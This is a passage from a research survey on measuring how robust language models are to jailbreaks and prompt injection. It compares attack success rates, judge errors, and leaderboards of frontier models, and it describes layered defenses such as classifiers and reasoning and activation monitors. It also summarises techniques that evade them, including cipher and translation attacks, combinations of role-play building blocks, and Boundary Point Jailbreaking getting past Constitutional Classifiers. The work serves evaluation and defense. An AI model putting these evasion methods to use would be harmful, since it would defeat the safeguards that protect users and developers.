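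The quality of the training attacks matters as well as their freshness. He et al. used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect prompt injections, then trained agents to resist them. PISmith was the stronger attacker against Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 4,282. The table gives the ASR of the most successful of three new attacks on the trained agents.

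| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of good answers | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The stronger attacker produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases. But each test had only 40 tasks, and three of the four differences were just one or two tasks. The other, 19 successes versus 11 in the first row, could also be chance. It is safer to conclude that doubling the attacker's success brought no visible benefit.

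He and colleagues suspect that both attackers found a few tricks and kept rewording them. They tested this by measuring how well the strategies in each collection explained attacks that neither attacker had seen. Both scores stopped improving early in the run. They then built an attacker that is rewarded for successful injections that use a new strategy. It had the highest success rate in training (70.54% on Qwen3-4B) and produced the most robust agents in all four settings, with ASRs of 2.5% to 20%, so a high success rate in training is not in itself a drawback. The new attacker also collected more examples, so variety may not fully explain the agents' robustness.

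### Does an unlimited budget prove too much?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of compute because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

*Risk Under Pressure* argues the opposite. Engineers judge locks and ciphers by the work needed to break them, and real attackers give up when an attack costs more than it earns. If one model is jailbroken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also objects to this and proposes a score that gives less weight to successes that took more steps. Measuring attacks in compute, as described earlier, also accounts for effort.

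Nasr and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they also counted the queries their search used. Without a defense, the median successful attack on GPT-5 Mini took 58 queries. With MELON it took 110, the most of any defense, although MELON is only fifth of the seven by ASR. With Prompt Sandwiching it took 38, fewer than with no defense. These medians leave out failed attempts. A ranking by queries would therefore differ from a ranking by ASR, but none of these defenses made successful attacks take many queries. An attacker can break most of them with 800 queries, which is not an exceptional number.

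Both measures matter to developers. A defense that fails after 100 queries may stop casual misuse of a chatbot, but it offers little protection where a single successful jailbreak gives an attacker access to a company's email.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two attack success rates is valid only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. Published comparisons often fail the first condition.

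In one case they examined, researchers reported an ASR of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, both against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers per request and kept the most harmful, while GCG got one answer. If the chance of success is p each time, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that make its answers vary a lot. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, though with a different judge. A defense tested with one answer per request will therefore look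 much stronger than the same defense tested with 50.

Even when comparisons use the same requests and the same judge, many let each attack keep its original search settings, so the budgets still differ, as *Fair ASR* (2026) points out. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed that changing the budgets can reverse a ranking. Against Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests led one that wraps them in fiction by 32 points. After the researchers allowed both attacks five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, it trailed by 50 points. Each attack also has many variants, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for reporting the spread across them instead of a single figure.

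The second condition, accuracy, depends mostly on the judge. Rearranging Pal's correction for judge errors gives the rate that a judge will measure, on average, when the true rate is α:

ASR = d · α + f · (1 − α)

where d and f are again the judge's rates of detected successes and false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack, with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

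| | Real successes detected (d) | Failures wrongly flagged (f) | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

If A and B were the same model with two different defenses, the judge alone would have determined their ranking. Pal's judge agreed with a human less often on the models with higher ASRs, so error rates do vary between models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used judges on replies from models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with 6,642 human labels, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. This probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary tests, because people labeled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful. That leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. But attacks that generate thousands of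 replies and keep the worst will collect these doubtful cases.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models and scored the replies in three ways. Requests translated into rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a check for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model with detailed instructions. A manual check of Vicuna's replies to this attack found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Across the eight attacks, the phrase check's ranking was negatively correlated with the language model's (ρ = −0.46).

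Stronger attacks make accurate judging harder, because an automated search will exploit any flaw in the score it is trying to raise. When the system trained by Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, it raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not a meaningful attack. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack. Comparing ten defenses on two models would then require 20 measurements per attack.

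## Do small-model results predict how easily frontier systems are jailbroken?

A direct test would apply the same list of defenses, including adversarial training, to several small models and to a frontier system. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because they don't have the weights, so the closest substitutes use defenses that don't require them. In one such test, results on small models correctly predicted the worst defense, but the best defense varied from one small model to another. Tests of frontier systems suggest that differences in robustness come mainly from the developer.

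### Add-on defenses from Llama 2 to GPT-4

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, tests three defenses on Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then one of the strongest commercial models. SmoothLLM randomly garbles ten copies of each input and bases its answer on the model's responses. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, such as the strings GCG produces. Erase-and-Check deletes up to 20 tokens and uses a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, to check whether the remaining text is harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over four attacks, with ranks in parentheses.

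| Defense | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 23.3 | 52.8 | 29.0 |
| Erase-and-Check | 10.5 (1) | 6.5 (2) | 3.3 (2) | 3.3 (1) |
| SmoothLLM | 50.0 (2) | 0.0 (1) | 2.3 (1) | 19.8 (2) |
| Perplexity filter | 62.5 (3) | 18.5 (3) | 19.5 (3) | 25.0 (3) |

The perplexity filter ranks last on all four models. The defenses rank in the same order on Vicuna-13B as on GPT-4, but a developer who tested only on Llama-2-7B would have chosen SmoothLLM. On GPT-4, the strongest of the four attacks succeeded on 56% of requests with SmoothLLM and on 10% with Erase-and-Check.

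Llama-2-7B was a poor test model mainly because it already resisted most of the attacks. Only one of the four attacks worked on more than 3% of requests when the model had no defense, so the order of the defenses depends almost entirely on that attack. The evidence from Vicuna-13B is also weak, because two rankings of only three defenses can easily match by chance. The researchers reused jailbreaks found against the undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to a defense would probably do better.

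*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison of 19 attacks and nine defenses on 49 models, from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every defense lowered the ASR. Paraphrasing and a meaning-preserving version of SmoothLLM, which both reword the input, did especially well. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 did the auxiliary work for every target, so these results don't depend on how well each model paraphrases its own inputs.

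The benefit varied a lot between models, and small open models gained more than large commercial ones. Shen and colleagues did not calculate how closely the rankings agree, and the result would mean little for the most robust models. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o each had an ASR below 3% without any defense, which is at most 57 successes in 1,900 attempts if each of the 19 attacks used all 100 requests. Defenses typically removed a third to a half of successes, which would leave roughly 29 to 38. Chance alone could shift each count by about ten, so nine defenses in that range would be nearly impossible to rank.

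The strongest defenses also had drawbacks that an ASR ranking leaves out. Some used up to five times as many tokens, and some lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. None of the nine defenses was adversarial training.

### Which attacks carry over?

A defense ranking depends on the attacks used to test the defenses, and developers often choose attacks that work well on small models. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, so we can check whether the attacks that work best on small models also work best on larger ones. The table gives the rank correlation (ρ) between the order of the attacks on three small models and on three larger or commercial ones, calculated from the published attack success rates.

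| Small model | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 100 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, but almost the same attacks work best on both. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, another large open model, are also about as easy to attack as a small model, with average ASRs of 61.6% and 61.8%, compared with 61.9% for Mistral-7B. Average ASR was much lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and OpenAI's o1-mini (16.8%), and results on the small models poorly predicted which attacks would work on these two.

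The LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests against the three small models and 99% against DeepSeek-V3, but on 5% against Claude and none against o1-mini. CipherChat, which encodes requests, had the lowest success rate of all 13 attacks on Qwen2.5-7B (14%) but the second highest on Claude (42.5%). Someone developing a defense on Qwen2.5-7B would probably prepare for LLM-Adaptive and ignore CipherChat, which would be the wrong choice for Claude.

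Xu and colleagues suspect that the newer commercial models resist jailbreaks better because they are trained to reason about safety rules before answering, have been extensively red-teamed by outsiders and have several layers of protection. They tested their five defenses only on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so we don't know whether defense rankings also differ between small and commercial models.

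### One set of attacks on four flagships

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the organization behind the scaling experiments by Howe and colleagues, tested the flagship models of four companies with the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. They used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

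They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from public sources. A computer combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They first tested each attack on 8 requests, and tested those that succeeded on at least half of them on 24 more. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of the 24 were then tested on the full set of 72.

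| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The ten combinations of these two models and five domains had almost the same ranking by average attack success rate under both kinds of attack (ρ = 0.93), so the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

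The dollar figures for Grok and Gemini are the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that measure, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports, Grok's weakest domain was cyber, at $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend, using roughly this formula:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

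In this estimate, the attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and tests it on about 100 only if it passes. The estimate also gives near-copies of the same trick less weight than separate discoveries. Among the four domains in which Grok failed, the cheapest is chemical weapons ($102) and the most expensive is cyber ($206). The models rank in the same order either way. Grok's median across domains is $164, Gemini's is $393, and both Claude's and GPT's are above $14,200.

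Timm and colleagues assign the $14,200 figure wherever they found no universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it reflects their search more than the models. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using the same toolkit would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. Even when none of 1,000 random attacks works, as many as 0.3% of all such attacks could still succeed.

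The three automated judges missed about 24% of the successful attacks that people identified and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, because running attacks that adjust to a model's responses would have cost too much at this scale.

### Provider, generation and size

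The four companies do not publish the sizes of these models, so the leaderboard cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the developer. But all four were flagship models, and the cost of jailbreaking them still varied more than 80-fold, even by the more cautious estimate.

The differences between developers also lasted from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks, while Grok 4.3 had many. Its successor, Grok 4.5, no longer had the ten biological ones that the expert had found, but it had about as many or more in the other four domains, and more overall in the random search.

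The security company F5 Labs (2026) publishes a monthly security score called CASI, on which higher is better. In July 2026, the latest flagships scored between 38% and 53% on F5 Labs' capability measure, while their CASI scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. The next month, F5 Labs placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 High in third place, with 93.31. Grok's rise from 16.25 to 93.31 within a few releases looks more like a change in safety training or filters than an effect of scale, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

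F5 Labs' scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, whose sizes are public, show how quickly an apparent size effect can vanish. In the May 2026 edition, F5 Labs reported these changes:

| Parameters (billions) | Previous CASI score | May 2026 CASI score |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 88.06 | 77.09 |
| 122 | 91.03 | 73.31 |
| 397 | 92.37 | 77.58 |

Before the update, each larger model scored higher. Afterward, the middle-sized model scored lowest and the other two were level. The models presumably had not changed, so the difference probably came from the tests. In the same edition, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano (74.73) scored above its flagship GPT-5.5 (65.35).

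A public competition produced similar results for agents. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated deployments, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell guns to a minor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Attacks hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

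More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, but the link was too inconsistent to predict robustness reliably. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability scores, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. Release date was no better a predictor. The link between capability and robustness was much weaker than the one Panfilov and colleagues found when language models attacked one another, perhaps because the attackers here were skilled people.

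In the competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others from the same developer, as with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Attacks that broke the most robust models usually transferred to weaker ones. A company that wants to predict how its largest model will fail can therefore probably learn more from its own smaller or older models than from another developer's 7-billion-parameter model. Attacks found on the weaker model will still miss some of the larger one's flaws and overstate others.

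### Does longer reasoning help?

In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied inference-time compute (the compute a model spends on reasoning before it answers) in two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The study used no adversarial training.

Longer reasoning helped most when the correct behavior was clear. In one experiment, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them answer 42 by controlling a passage they had been told to ignore. At any given attack strength, the success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. Web pages with planted instructions gave the same result in most settings. In a few cases the success rate first rose, apparently because a model that reasons very little can't follow the attacker's instructions either. Small models sometimes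 look safe because they have the same limitation.

The results for jailbreaks were less consistent. The models became steadily more robust to 35 published jailbreaks as they reasoned for longer. But an automated attacker that reworded harmful requests after each failure succeeded within a few attempts, however long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think the scoring partly explains this, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, so answering it might not have broken OpenAI's rules.

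They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They then tried each level's successful prompts on the other four.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

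Jailbreaking took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, and almost the same number at each of the middle three. Prompts from other levels worked about equally often at levels 3 to 5. More reasoning therefore slowed people down, but they could still jailbreak the model.

Later results on reasoning are mixed. In the agent competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro, and extra reasoning time made almost no difference to o3-mini. Timm and colleagues, by contrast, write that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, and they ran Grok and Gemini at the highest settings available. Both can be right if reasoning helps a model apply rules it already recognizes as relevant but does little once an attacker has persuaded it that a different rule applies.

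Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can monitor for unusually short reasoning. A ranking of defenses tested on 7-billion-parameter chat models that answer immediately doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning or this weakness.

### The layers around a frontier model

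Most defenses ranked on small models change the model itself, while frontier developers also put other systems around it. Besides input and output filters, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers that some developers already use:

- Reasoning monitors read the model's intermediate reasoning, where a plan to comply may appear before the answer does.
- Activation monitors are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it generates text. They can be harder to fool than a text filter because they depend on how the model itself has understood the request.
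- Training can also teach a model to put its developer's instructions above a user's.

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, filters that enforce written rules, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI deployed several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues attribute both companies' strong results to more than a year of work on layered protections. They also cite the successor to Anthropic's classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), as an example of monitoring a model's internal activity.

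Layers such as filters can change which training method is best. For example, a hypothetical filter might stop 95% of the rephrased requests that would otherwise succeed, but only 10% of those in cipher.

| Setup | ASR, cipher | ASR, rephrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method A, no filter | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Training method B, no filter | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Training method A with filter | 18% | 0.3% | 9.1% |
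| Training method B with filter | 4.5% | 2% | 3.3% |

A training method that beats another on a small model tested alone can be the worse choice behind a filter if the other method stops the attacks that the filter misses. CAT and PAP-AT have opposite weaknesses, so their order could reverse in this way. To predict the order on a deployed system, a researcher would have to test each training method together with the system's filters.

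Developers also use adversarial training on larger models. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had adversarially fine-tuned Gemini against prompt injections. The FAR.AI test measured jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, so the 18 universal jailbreaks against Gemini 3.1 Pro are weak evidence of whether that training worked.

An attack that adapts to the filters can still get through them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated black-box attack that searches for text to place before a request so that the filter lets the request through. BPJ got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the Constitutional Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

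The 92% rate represents 23 of only 25 harmful biology requests. It also covers only the filter, so an evasion could count as successful even if the model refused, and the figures are not directly comparable with the ASRs above. Even so, FAR.AI's zero for Claude Fable 5 is hard to read as evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. The newer model may have better protection, but FAR.AI explicitly left out BPJ and similar attacks.

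Xander Davies, who leads work on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute and helped develop BPJ, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers found a way through the safeguards of every frontier system they examined, but that dedicated engineering had made this much harder. The effort needed to break these systems is therefore a more useful measure than whether anyone can break them, because testers have so far always succeeded.

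### What a successful jailbreak is worth

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive a worse answer than an ordinary user would. Researchers call this drop in quality the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues measured it on Claude models of increasing capability, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

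| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of accuracy, relative to no jailbreak | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| Average loss in percentage points | 20.4 | 7.1 |

Much of the difference comes from jailbreaks that use ciphers, which made up 19 of the 28. A weaker model often fails to decode the question, while a stronger one decodes it and can still solve it. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. BPJ lowered its accuracy by just 2%, and versions that fooled the filter more thoroughly did not lower it more.

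An ASR that counts only whether the model complied therefore underestimates the danger of the stronger model. A rough measure of useful help per attempt is

useful help = ASR × normal accuracy × share of accuracy kept

Suppose a small model has an ASR of 60% and normally answers 50% of technical questions correctly, while a large one has an ASR of 20% and normally answers 80% correctly. These figures are invented, but suppose also that the jailbroken models keep the same shares of their normal accuracy as Haiku 4.5 (67%) and Opus 4.6 (92%). An attacker then gets a correct harmful answer on about 20% of attempts with the small model and about 15% with the large one. The small model's ASR is three times as high, but it gives correct harmful answers only about a third more often. Including harder questions that only the large model can answer would make the large model relatively more useful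 to an attacker.

The same correction applies to defenses. Suppose one defense on a small model blocks every fluent jailbreak but lets ciphers through, while another blocks every cipher but lets fluent jailbreaks through. If their ASRs are equal, the first is safer on a model that can't decode the ciphers. On a frontier model that can decode them, the first defense largely loses this advantage, even if neither ASR changes. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

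Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. Averaged over all models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the test that demands the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test of biology knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with an agent on a longer task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even though the agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Multiple-choice questions only approximate the help a real attacker would want, and all the models came from Anthropic.
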